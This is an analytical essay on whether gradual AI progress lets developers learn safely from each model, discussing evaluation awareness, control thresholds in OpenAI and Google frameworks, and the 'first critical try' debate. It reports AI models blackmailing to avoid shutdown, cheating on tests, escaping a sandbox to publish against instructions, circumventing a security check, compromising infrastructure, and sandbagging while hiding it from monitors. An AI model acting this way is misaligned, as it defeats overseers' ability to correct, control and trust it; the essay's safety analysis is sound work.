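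AI systems have produced impressive early results on one safety problem, how a weaker AI model can train a stronger one. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) describes how Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a training method recovered. Human researchers reached 23 per cent in seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 97 per cent in five. The copies worked for 800 hours in total, and their computing cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

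But this problem came with a score, so the AI researchers could try an idea, see whether the score improved and try again. Much of safety research has no such score. For example, nobody can look up how a model will behave when it first has a real chance to escape human control. If AI labour helps most where results are easy to measure, it will tend to speed up capability research more than safety research, because companies have spent years building benchmarks for capabilities. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" that alignment and safety will keep pace, and Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear they won't. Shah and colleagues' argument depends on AI being about as useful for safety as for capabilities, but the one experiment that supports this used the kind of task on which AI does best.

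### Checking what AI produces

Even if AI does safety research quickly, someone has to check whether it is right. Shah and colleagues want people to be able to do this efficiently. Suppose a company's reviewers can examine 20 results a month. If AI raises monthly output from 20 results to 200 and 5 per cent have serious flaws, ten results will be flawed and the reviewers will see only one of them on average. The company can add AI reviewers, but it then has to find out whether it can trust them.

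Automated tests can't replace the reviewers. In work listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers found that about half of the AI-written programming changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests would not have been accepted by the software's maintainers. Safety tests have another weakness, because a model can behave differently when it recognises one. METR's Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the situation looks fake. An AI researcher that used such tests to evaluate its successor could honestly report good results and still be wrong about the successor.

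Some safety research is much easier to check. An AI researcher can prove that it can get past a monitor by doing so, and engineers can then repair the monitor. Nobody can confirm so directly that no way past the monitor remains. AI labour should therefore help companies find weaknesses sooner than it helps them establish that a system is safe. That would be a large benefit, but a company deciding whether to train a more powerful model needs to know whether any serious weaknesses remain.

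### Decisions at human speed

The remaining input is human judgement, which AI speeds up much less. Suppose preparing for each new model takes nine months, including three months of discussion and decisions that only people can handle. Even if AI does the other six months' work instantly, the company can't be ready for models that arrive less than three months apart.

Outside oversight is slower still. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. In the explosive growth example, the tenth doubling would have ended before they finished. At the pace they measured, Anthropic made about as much progress during their visit as it would have made in five months at its old rate.

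The public also learned of the acceleration late. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Regulators who relied on the public version would have been nearly three months behind.

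Companies can act faster when the danger is inside their own computers. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. But restricting one model does not necessarily slow research overall. When OpenAI imposed tighter security on its Astra model in August, the computing used for Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59 per cent in a week, but its researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop by moving work to other models.

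In a joint statement reproduced by Clark, AI leaders including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence warn that capability could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Continuity relative to inputs provides intermediate models to learn from, but it doesn't provide that option. A company still has to stop at each model for long enough to learn from it.

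## Does learning from deployment depend on continuity?

Releasing an AI system helps make the next one safe only if four conditions hold: the current system's failures resemble the next one's, people discover those failures by using the system, each failure is survivable, and the company has time to fix it before taking the next step. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on all four, though OpenAI doesn't set it out in these terms. If capability grows smoothly as inputs increase, that directly supports only the first condition. Slow progress in calendar time matters mainly because it gives the company time to make fixes.

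### What each premise needs

Lessons from one system's failures apply to the next only if the two systems are alike. For that, capability must grow smoothly with compute, data and research effort, and the company must increase those inputs in small steps. Progress can still be fast, because two models trained a month apart can be as similar as two trained a year apart.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives some evidence that successive models resemble each other in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Among the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, o1 was often deceptive in evaluations, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to almost nothing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it remained that low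 in later Claude models. Leike adds that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce.

The premise that use reveals failures needs neither continuity nor slow progress. Users would find the flaws of a model that was far above the trend just as they find those of a model on it. What matters is how much people use the model. If a failure occurs in a share p of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tasks is

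1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in one task in 100,000, a test of 2,000 tasks has a 2 per cent chance of catching it, whereas a million tasks of ordinary use should produce about ten cases.

Learning from deployment also requires someone to recognise the failures. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which users and testers can see 80, and the company repairs nine-tenths of those. The model still has 8 visible faults and 20 hidden ones. Another round of repairs would improve its record further but leave the hidden faults untouched. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have so far shown little scheming or collusion, so developers can use one model to monitor another. If models did start to scheme, he warns, researchers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

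Whether a failure is survivable depends on what the model can do and what it has access to. Continuity helps because a weak version of a dangerous ability will usually appear before a strong one, so the first failure of its kind is likely to be mild. This isn't guaranteed, since a small gain in ability could cause a much larger increase in damage. Slow progress gives people longer to build defences before a catastrophe, but doesn't make the catastrophe itself more survivable.

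Even if capability increases smoothly with its inputs, it can grow too quickly in calendar time for people to fix what goes wrong.

### The cost of delay

While a company works on a repair, the capability of its models, or of its competitors' models, keeps growing:

capability gained before the fix = growth rate × delay

If models gain 15 index points a year, they gain 5 points during a four-month delay before a fix arrives. At 30 points a year they gain 10, even without a sudden jump. These figures are close to Anthropic's. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5, the first model in which the blackmail problem had almost disappeared, a little over four months later, on 29 September. Anthropic's models were then gaining about 15 points a year on the company's own index, and it later calculated that the pace had risen to almost 29 if the trend changed in November 2025. Ten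 points is roughly the difference between o1-mini and o3 on Epoch AI's index, so a fix designed for a model like o1-mini would arrive when models were about as capable as o3.

The company has to halve its delay to two months to keep the gap at 5 points when growth doubles. If growth speeds up during the delay, the gap is larger than the current rate would produce. For example, if the rate rises steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over a four-month delay, the gap is 7.5 points.

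Full automation of AI research could make the gap much larger. In a response published with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that it would bring three to five years of progress in one, which he considers a more muted acceleration than some others predict. The old rate of 15 points a year would rise to between 45 and 75, and a four-month delay would leave a gap of 15 to 25 points. To keep the gap at 5 points, the company would have to notice, understand and repair each failure within 24 to 41 days.

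The company can also wait until the repair is ready before it trains or uses anything stronger. Its own gap is then zero, but its competitors gain those 10 points in the four months while it waits. The formula therefore also measures how far a cautious company falls behind if nobody else waits.

A commenter on *Continuity assumptions*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, argued that continuous change is in practice the same as a jump if it happens faster than people can observe and respond to it. Another commenter imagined a new algorithm that took an AI from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that a developer with good oversight could still stop the training at about human level, which would be impossible if the AI skipped the levels in between. He is right in principle, but an unattended eight-hour night would be a third of that time,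 so the oversight would have to stop the run automatically. A third commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have reached a plateau at human level while it continued to improve.

### The first critical try

Even if progress is continuous and slow, the consequences of a failure may suddenly become much more serious. A river that rises a centimetre an hour does little damage until it reaches the top of the levee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make this kind of argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and develop it on the book's website in *A Closer Look at Before and After*.

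They distinguish the period before any AI can kill everyone or resist correction from the period after. Developers can learn from repeated failures in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, when a failure could be final. However much developers experiment beforehand, nobody can test those methods under the later conditions without risking such a failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a dictator. To test whether a colleague called Bob could be trusted with a country, someone might first make him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI that can't take over likewise has a reason to behave well, which it loses once it can take over. The invented AI described earlier, which tried to escape only when its chance of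 success exceeded 80 per cent, would change its behaviour for the same reason.

One remedy is to trick an AI into believing it could take over and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick is different from one that could actually take over, and that being told it has a weapon is different from having built the weapon and understanding it in detail. Researchers could try to read the AI's thoughts instead, but they would need a theory of how those thoughts change as the AI becomes more intelligent. That theory would first be fully tested at the same moment as the AI. Having several superintelligences police one another has the same problem, because that arrangement also has to work the first time.

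They also warn that a theory with an impressive record can fail in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions in a huge range of cases, and its few anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, looked minor. But engineers who relied on it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have failed.

### Does gradual progress give more than one chance?

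In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier objects that the book's argument needs a radical discontinuity. She thinks humanity will have more than one chance if AI progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

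Max Harms, an alignment researcher, defends the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that people get only one attempt to deflect it. Everything they know about spacecraft is relevant, but they couldn't try again if they failed, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Researchers would learn something useful from a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt, but they wouldn't gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms also notes that the AI in the book's takeover story can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity.

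Collier replied in a comment on the same essay that she was claiming only that there is a strong argument that gradual progress might save humanity, not that it definitely would. She and Harms agree more than they seem to. Harms accepts that a long period with weaker systems would probably improve alignment research, and Collier's argument doesn't require anyone to survive a successful takeover. They disagree about how much researchers can learn from the earlier systems.

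Christiano had separated those questions in his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, but argues that what researchers learn beforehand can help. They can already study small-scale versions of alignment failures, including an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. He also argues that a method doesn't have to carry over from unintelligent systems to highly intelligent ones in a single step, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. In his view, an AI would also find it hard to hide its abilities for long, because training constantly favours systems that do impressive things.

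Christiano doesn't conclude that ordinary trial and error will be enough. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Nothing would then force them to solve it until it was too late. Harms similarly thinks the warning signs so far are too subtle to make most developers change course. So even if deployment reveals a failure in time, the company may make a repair that is good enough for the product but inadequate for a more dangerous successor.

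Leike offers some direct evidence on whether models behave well only because they suspect a test. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and removed it. The resulting model recognised tests less often and was also less misaligned. If it had been behaving well mainly because it suspected a test, it should have behaved worse. This is encouraging evidence about Opus 4.5, but that model had no realistic chance of taking over, so the experiment can't show what a model with such a chance would do.

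*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers another reply, that the safe and dangerous periods may be similar in the ways that matter. A machine moved from America to Australia faces countless new conditions, but few of them affect whether it works. This is a fair answer to the claim that any difference is fatal. But Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a specific difference, the AI's opportunity to take over, which is directly relevant to whether it will try.

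Even if the first model capable of taking over is only an ordinary step beyond earlier models, its risk may be unacceptable. Suppose a company has trained 20 successive models and its safety methods failed unexpectedly on two of them. If the next model is like the others, the chance of another unexpected failure is about one in ten. Not every such failure would lead to a takeover, but a rate that is tolerable for chatbots is far too high for a model that could make its failure permanent. Continuity gives the company a reason to trust its record, but that record has to be much better than is normal in product development.

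Kulveit thinks continuity helps because it implies intermediate systems, such as an AI that has begun to deceive people but is still bad at it. A developer that constantly tested for deception could then notice an increase and slow down or stop. Intermediate systems might also help align slightly stronger ones. But he writes that "continuity does not imply safety". Even if every individual AI were almost perfectly aligned, people could end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

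A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that even a slow takeoff has a day on which an AI first becomes able to kill everyone, and that this AI differs in an important way from the almost identical one released the day before. Kulveit answered that the world could try to prevent any single system from ever gaining that ability by strengthening its defences as AI improves. This is the most useful reply, because whether an AI can kill everyone depends on the defences as well as on the AI. But the strategy is demanding, as people would need defences in many areas. The commenter listed nuclear weapons, plagues, power grids and several others, and argued that some defences may be harder to build than the attacks. If seven defences are needed and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready in time, the chance that all seven will be ready is only about 48 per cent.

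Leike hopes to avoid aligning superintelligence directly. He wants a model that is about as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest of the work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a similar route. Human researchers could still understand such a model's work, so they would be less likely to face an unfamiliar system on the critical try. Someone would still eventually have to rely on its solution. A commenter on *The Problem*, a LessWrong essay, estimates that a three-year period with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. That figure is only a judgement, but it is a reasonable way to think about gradual progress, which can greatly reduce the danger without removing it.

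### What would survive a jump

OpenAI also deploys iteratively to spread the benefits of AI and to give society time to adapt. People would keep the benefits of existing systems even if a sudden capability jump followed.

They would keep some of the adaptation too. If programmers have used an earlier model to find and repair a flaw in widely used software, a much stronger model can't exploit that flaw. A hospital that has practised working without its computers can do so again, whatever shuts them down. Adaptation to the habits of old models would be less useful. People who have learned to recognise a clumsy AI-written scam may be no better prepared for a convincing one. Barak doubts that society has adapted much. He writes that governments and institutions are failing to prepare for AI's growing abilities in biology and computer security, for economic disruption, or for threats to democracy.

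A sudden jump would weaken some layers of defence more than others. As with Google DeepMind's plan, limits on a model's access would remain more effective than monitors designed for earlier models. The ability to pause a model would also remain useful if the company still controls the model and somebody notices the problem.

Restricted release becomes more valuable when a model is surprisingly capable. If a model causes harm in one task out of 10,000, a trial of 20,000 tasks should produce two incidents, while a release covering 20 million would produce about 2,000. The further a model exceeded its forecast, the smaller a company could make the first group of users. Even if no lesson from earlier models applied, the company would still learn something from the trial, because users would be testing the new model itself. However, the trial would protect people only against failures that a small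 group could survive, and it would miss most rare failures.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI had to use several of these measures. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane could work by itself for very long periods, and OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, this use exposed failures that pre-release tests had missed.

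Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, it found a weakness in its isolated environment and posted a research result on a public website. The task's instructions called for a public post, but OpenAI had told the model to share results only inside the company. In another case, it got around a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

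Short tests can easily miss such behaviour. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work. A one-hour test would catch this about once in a thousand runs, but a 100-hour job has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one violation. Running more short tests would reveal a steady risk like this, but not one that appears only late in a job. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions the longer they worked.

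OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that examines the model's full sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

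The episode supports iterative deployment in important ways. Deployment revealed failures that testing had missed, the failures were survivable, and OpenAI paused access to give itself time for repairs. OpenAI also found that better scores on the new tests correlated with safer behaviour in real use, so the lessons applied beyond the original incidents.

This case gives much less support to the premise that one system's failures resemble the next one's. Experience with models that gave up at a barrier had not prepared OpenAI for one that spent an hour looking for a way through. The change need not have been a jump in general capability, because a model that was only somewhat more persistent could find a weakness that earlier models had missed. OpenAI still needed experience with the new model to discover the problem, and that experience would have come too late if the first such failure had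 been catastrophic.

The harm was small partly because the model had a harmless aim. It had published a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but others had already seen the technique, and six later record-setting entries in the same research contest cited it. If the model had published something dangerous, withdrawing the post wouldn't have undone the damage. The model was limited to internal use, but its effects still spread outside the company.

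The model was also open about what it was doing. In the security check case, it wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was trying to get around the restriction. A monitor is much less effective against a model that hides its intentions, so the monitor's success here is weak evidence about the schemers that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

OpenAI's test of the repairs is limited because, as the company acknowledges, the model won't necessarily misbehave again in a recreated situation. Its behaviour is partly random, and the reconstruction is imperfect. On the day OpenAI published its account, it shut down its training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That doesn't prove that the new monitor failed, since OpenAI had built it for one model's internal use. But a company that runs agents in many places has to apply each lesson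 in all of them.

OpenAI concluded that the experience showed the importance of iterative deployment. The experience does support deploying in small, reversible stages. But all of the learning came from use inside the company, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that releasing a model to the public makes the next one safer.

### When outsiders get the model later

Companies have begun to use their strongest models internally, or offer them to a few customers, before releasing them to the public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without a public release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies on 26 June 2026, after showing the model to the US government for about a month. OpenAI said that it had limited the preview at the government's request and that it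 believed in broad access.

Government testers examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer their questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions, and Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) gives 9 July as the public release date. Even at 30 index points a year, models would gain only about one point in the 13 days between the preview and that date. The restriction therefore made little difference to the size of the step the public faced.

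A longer delay leaves the public further behind. If a company keeps its best model to itself for six months while capability grows by 30 points a year, the public is 15 points behind. But if the company releases every model six months late, the public still gets the same small steps as the employees. The step becomes large if the company skips several models and then releases a much stronger one, or if a competitor releases an equally strong model without warning.

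A model can also affect people who have never used it. Mathematicians had to respond to OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture without access to the system that produced it. If someone stole an internal model, or if it escaped its developer's control, the rest of the world would face the whole capability gap at once, without the practice the company had gained from its small steps.

Internal use is good for finding some kinds of failure, such as misaligned behaviour in AI agents. Employees give a model long, difficult tasks and know enough to notice when its work is wrong, and the company can record everything the model does. But employees are a poor sample of the public. They are unlikely to try to commit fraud with the model or become emotionally dependent on it, so the company learns little about misuse or effects on vulnerable people.

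A trial with a small group of customers does little to reveal rare failures. If 20 companies each give a model 1,000 tasks a day for 13 days, the model performs 260,000 tasks. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has only a 23 per cent chance of appearing in that time. A public release with ten million tasks a day should produce about ten such failures on the first day, when it is too late to confine them to a trial.

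Choosing early users carefully can partly make up for having few of them. If they maintain important software or defend hospitals and banks, they can repair weaknesses before criminals have the same model. This benefits everyone who depends on their work, but organisations outside the group still get less practice.

Governments can also interrupt learning from deployment. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline. Such an order can reduce misuse, but it also stops outsiders from learning about the models, while the developer may be able to continue its internal work. If access returns only with a stronger model, users face a larger jump in capability than the developer did.

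Developers can reduce the difference by publishing what they learn. OpenAI's July account allows other companies to test their own long-running models for similar behaviour before anyone uses them. However, OpenAI chose which incidents to describe and published the account about two months after announcing what the model had achieved. Reading the account also doesn't give a hospital's security team any practice against the model itself.

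## What the companies have committed to do if progress turns abrupt

Learning from one model to the next protects people only if the company stops when a model gets ahead of what the company has learned. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy includes a rule for when to stop. Their safety frameworks come closer. These public policies list dangerous abilities in advance and set out what the company will do when a model has them. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises to have particular safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI that improves AI, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one for speeding up AI research and one for automating it.

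OpenAI has also discussed slowing down in less formal texts, including *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) and *An Alien Mind*, a September 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Pachocki.

| Text | What counts | Who judges | What must happen | Can the company change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security | Yes |
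| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | The same | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Yes, and it may relax safeguards if a rival has weaker ones |
| Google, research acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | An internal governance body | Adequate security, plus safeguards before public release or high-risk internal use | Yes, with a review at least once a year |
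| Google, research automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same | The same, with a higher recommended level of security | Yes, as above |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI is getting close to recursive self-improvement | Not stated | Nothing specific: a slowdown is a question for the whole field | It is not a commitment |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Too little confidence in alignment and monitoring | OpenAI | Withhold further scaling "as needed" | Yes |

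### OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds

The current Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI published its strategy. In May 2026, when OpenAI added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to deal with legal requirements, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI made self-improvement its own category in the April 2025 version, having previously treated it as part of a model's autonomy. Its stated reason was the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with severe consequences that would be hard to predict. OpenAI was therefore preparing for a very fast acceleration within weeks of basing its strategy on continuous progress.

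The time limit for Critical is easiest to follow in weeks. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, and its example of a fivefold speed-up is completing such a step in four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024. One quick generation isn't enough, because the company has to keep up the pace for "several months". The amount of progress it makes in that time is

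progress at the 2024 pace = speed-up × duration

OpenAI would make 15 months' progress before the threshold applied if "several" means three months, and 30 months' progress, or six and a half generations, if it means six. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, puts the total at about three years because it includes progress made while research was speeding up to five times the old pace. A company that worked at four times its 2024 pace for a year would make four years' progress without meeting this part of the definition.

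METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the old pace, is far below that level. William MacAskill guesses that full automation would bring three to five years' progress in one year, and only the top of that range would reach it. According to the same post, Anthropic set its own threshold at a factor of two.

OpenAI could also reach Critical by building a superhuman research scientist. It calls this the leading indicator because such an AI should appear before research has sped up fivefold, but it doesn't explain how it would recognise one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists OpenAI's current tests, which include finding bugs in real OpenAI experiments that took researchers hours or days to fix, writing fast low-level code for the company's own chips, and improving the training of a small language model within a time limit. These mainly test research engineering, and a model could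 do well on all of them without having good ideas about what to study.

The High threshold is much lower than Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents were already working 3.1 days for every day of human work, which on hours alone is more than one assistant for each researcher. But a model that reaches High requires only better security. OpenAI says that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical would demand, so the time between the two thresholds is its time to prepare. It would not have that time if a jump took a model straight past both.

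### Speed in calendar time

The fivefold threshold is based on calendar time, which is not part of Shah and colleagues' definition of continuity. Progress could be continuous by that definition and still count as Critical, because OpenAI's oversight might no longer be able to find and reduce new risks fast enough.

The threshold is less useful for a true discontinuity. Suppose OpenAI's researchers discover a training method that makes the next model four generations better than the last, and then progress returns to normal. The time limit doesn't apply, because no AI caused the jump and the faster pace didn't last for months. The model therefore counts as Critical for self-improvement only if it is a superhuman researcher.

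OpenAI's other thresholds would still offer some protection, because they depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. If the new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI would have to hold it back until it had adequate safeguards, even if the previous model had been no help at all. That rule works after a jump of any size, provided OpenAI tests the model before releasing it.

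OpenAI's closest thing to a rule about unexpected gains is its list of models that it must test. The list includes every new frontier model it plans to release, as well as minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". An unexpected gain therefore requires testing, but OpenAI can carry on as before if the model stays below every threshold. The framework also covers models still in training. At that stage, OpenAI chooses a version to test only if its forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous before release, so a model that far exceeded its forecast would be the most likely to miss early testing.

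Tests can also fail because a model does badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, the model could hide it from the monitors that read its reasoning. Under its framework, OpenAI would respond by finding a way to draw out the model's real ability or by assuming a cautious upper limit. That is sensible, but after a jump the company would have little basis for choosing the limit.

### The first Critical model

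OpenAI has declared one model Critical, for cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only in February.

On 22 tasks that involved breaking software of the kind OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra succeeded ten times and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, succeeded once. The security company Irregular found that Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59 per cent, up from 27. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system without human guidance. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which could have been an argument for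 a lower rating, but OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September.

Under the framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a Critical cyber model, as with self-improvement, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. With Astra, OpenAI announced stricter controls together with its finding, and paused only the activities that did not yet meet them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported on 18 August that some training and testing of Astra complied, while a significant number of tasks remained on hold. It restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

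This was probably consistent with the wording, because the halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* what safeguards it needs. OpenAI could end the halt almost immediately by writing its new standard on the day it finds the danger. A separate rule, which seems to have constrained OpenAI in August, requires a Critical model to have sufficient safeguards throughout its development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The commitment in the table therefore doesn't require development to stop completely for months.

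The episode also shows how hard it is to update a safety framework before the update is needed. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Sixteen months later it was still applying the 2025 definition to Astra and promising an update. Having a written threshold still helped. The finding changed what OpenAI did, at what the company calls great cost and delay to its research, and OpenAI told the public within a day.

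OpenAI's earlier pause had a different cause. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI attributes the pause to the break-in, not to a capability threshold, so the company used its own discretion to respond to a problem it had not identified through its thresholds.

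Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team behind this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

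### Google's thresholds and the gaps between tests

Google's acceleration threshold also concerns speed in calendar time, but it doesn't specify a number. "Substantially" could mean a doubling, in which case a company in Anthropic's position would have reached the threshold, or something closer to OpenAI's factor of five. Like OpenAI's time limit, the threshold can be met only after people have used a model to speed up progress. The automation threshold depends on what a model can do, so Google could in principle detect that a model has met it before research speeds up.

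Google may use records of its own progress, as well as tests, to judge either one. It reasons that criminals might try harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model, but nobody is likely to try harder than Google to use Google's models for AI research. That is a good reason to trust internal data here, although relying on it leaves outsiders with little to check.

Google's commitment is milder than OpenAI's halt. Google can keep developing a model that has reached either threshold as long as it considers the model secure enough against theft and tampering. It needs further safeguards only for public release and high-risk internal use, which also require a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Letting a model run much of Google's AI research would presumably count as high-risk, so the rule could still slow a self-improvement loop. But if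 the safety case failed, Google would not have to stop training a stronger model by other means.

Google has one lower threshold relevant to sudden changes in behaviour. It applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

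All of this depends on testing the model in time, and Google can safely leave a gap between tests only if no model can cross a dangerous level within it. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, was more specific about the size of the gaps. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google planned to test its models every time effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Google intended the tests to give warning at least one sixfold step before the danger level.

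With the growth rates in Shah and colleagues' paper, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. Compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms add a factor of about 2.8, so effective compute grows about 11-fold. The time between tests in years is

log(6) ÷ log(11.3) ≈ 0.74

If total progress doubled in speed, the tests would come every four and a half months, and if it became five times as fast, about every 54 days. An interval based on inputs has the advantage of shortening when research speeds up. The three-month interval for fine-tuning is fixed, so a company that was improving its models twice as fast would make twice as much progress between those tests.

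But even a testing interval based on inputs is safe only if capability follows its trend. On the invented index, which rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a sixfold increase adds 7.8 points. If models become dangerous at 150, Google can safely wait for the next test after a model scores 141, since the next score should be just under 149. If the index starts rising by 50 points per tenfold increase, however, the same sixfold step adds 39 points, and Google could follow its schedule exactly and still not learn that models had passed 150 until one scored 180.

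A single discovery can exceed the sixfold margin. If a new training method improves a model as much as ten times the compute would, effective compute grows tenfold on the day the company adopts it. The company can respond by testing immediately, but only if it already knows how large the gain is, which it may not learn until it has trained and tested a model.

Google's current framework sets no fixed interval for testing models. The company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if the model has become materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for releasing it. Alert thresholds are supposed to flag any model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up so much that they no longer give enough warning.

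The new approach is in one respect better suited to abrupt progress, because Google can respond to a series of surprises, whereas a fixed sixfold interval would stay the same. But Google has to notice that the pace has changed, and the first sign of a jump may be a model that has already crossed the threshold. Tying full assessments to releases also leaves a gap for models that do their most important work inside the company. Google partly fills this gap by checking a model's size, benchmark scores and other characteristics when a round of post-training ends.

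When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the danger level and then draws up a plan, so the response is not fixed in advance here either. If Google decides that the model is still far from the danger level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This prevents a badly chosen threshold from delaying harmless models, but it also lets the company change a threshold that a model has just reached.

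### OpenAI's later statements about slowing down

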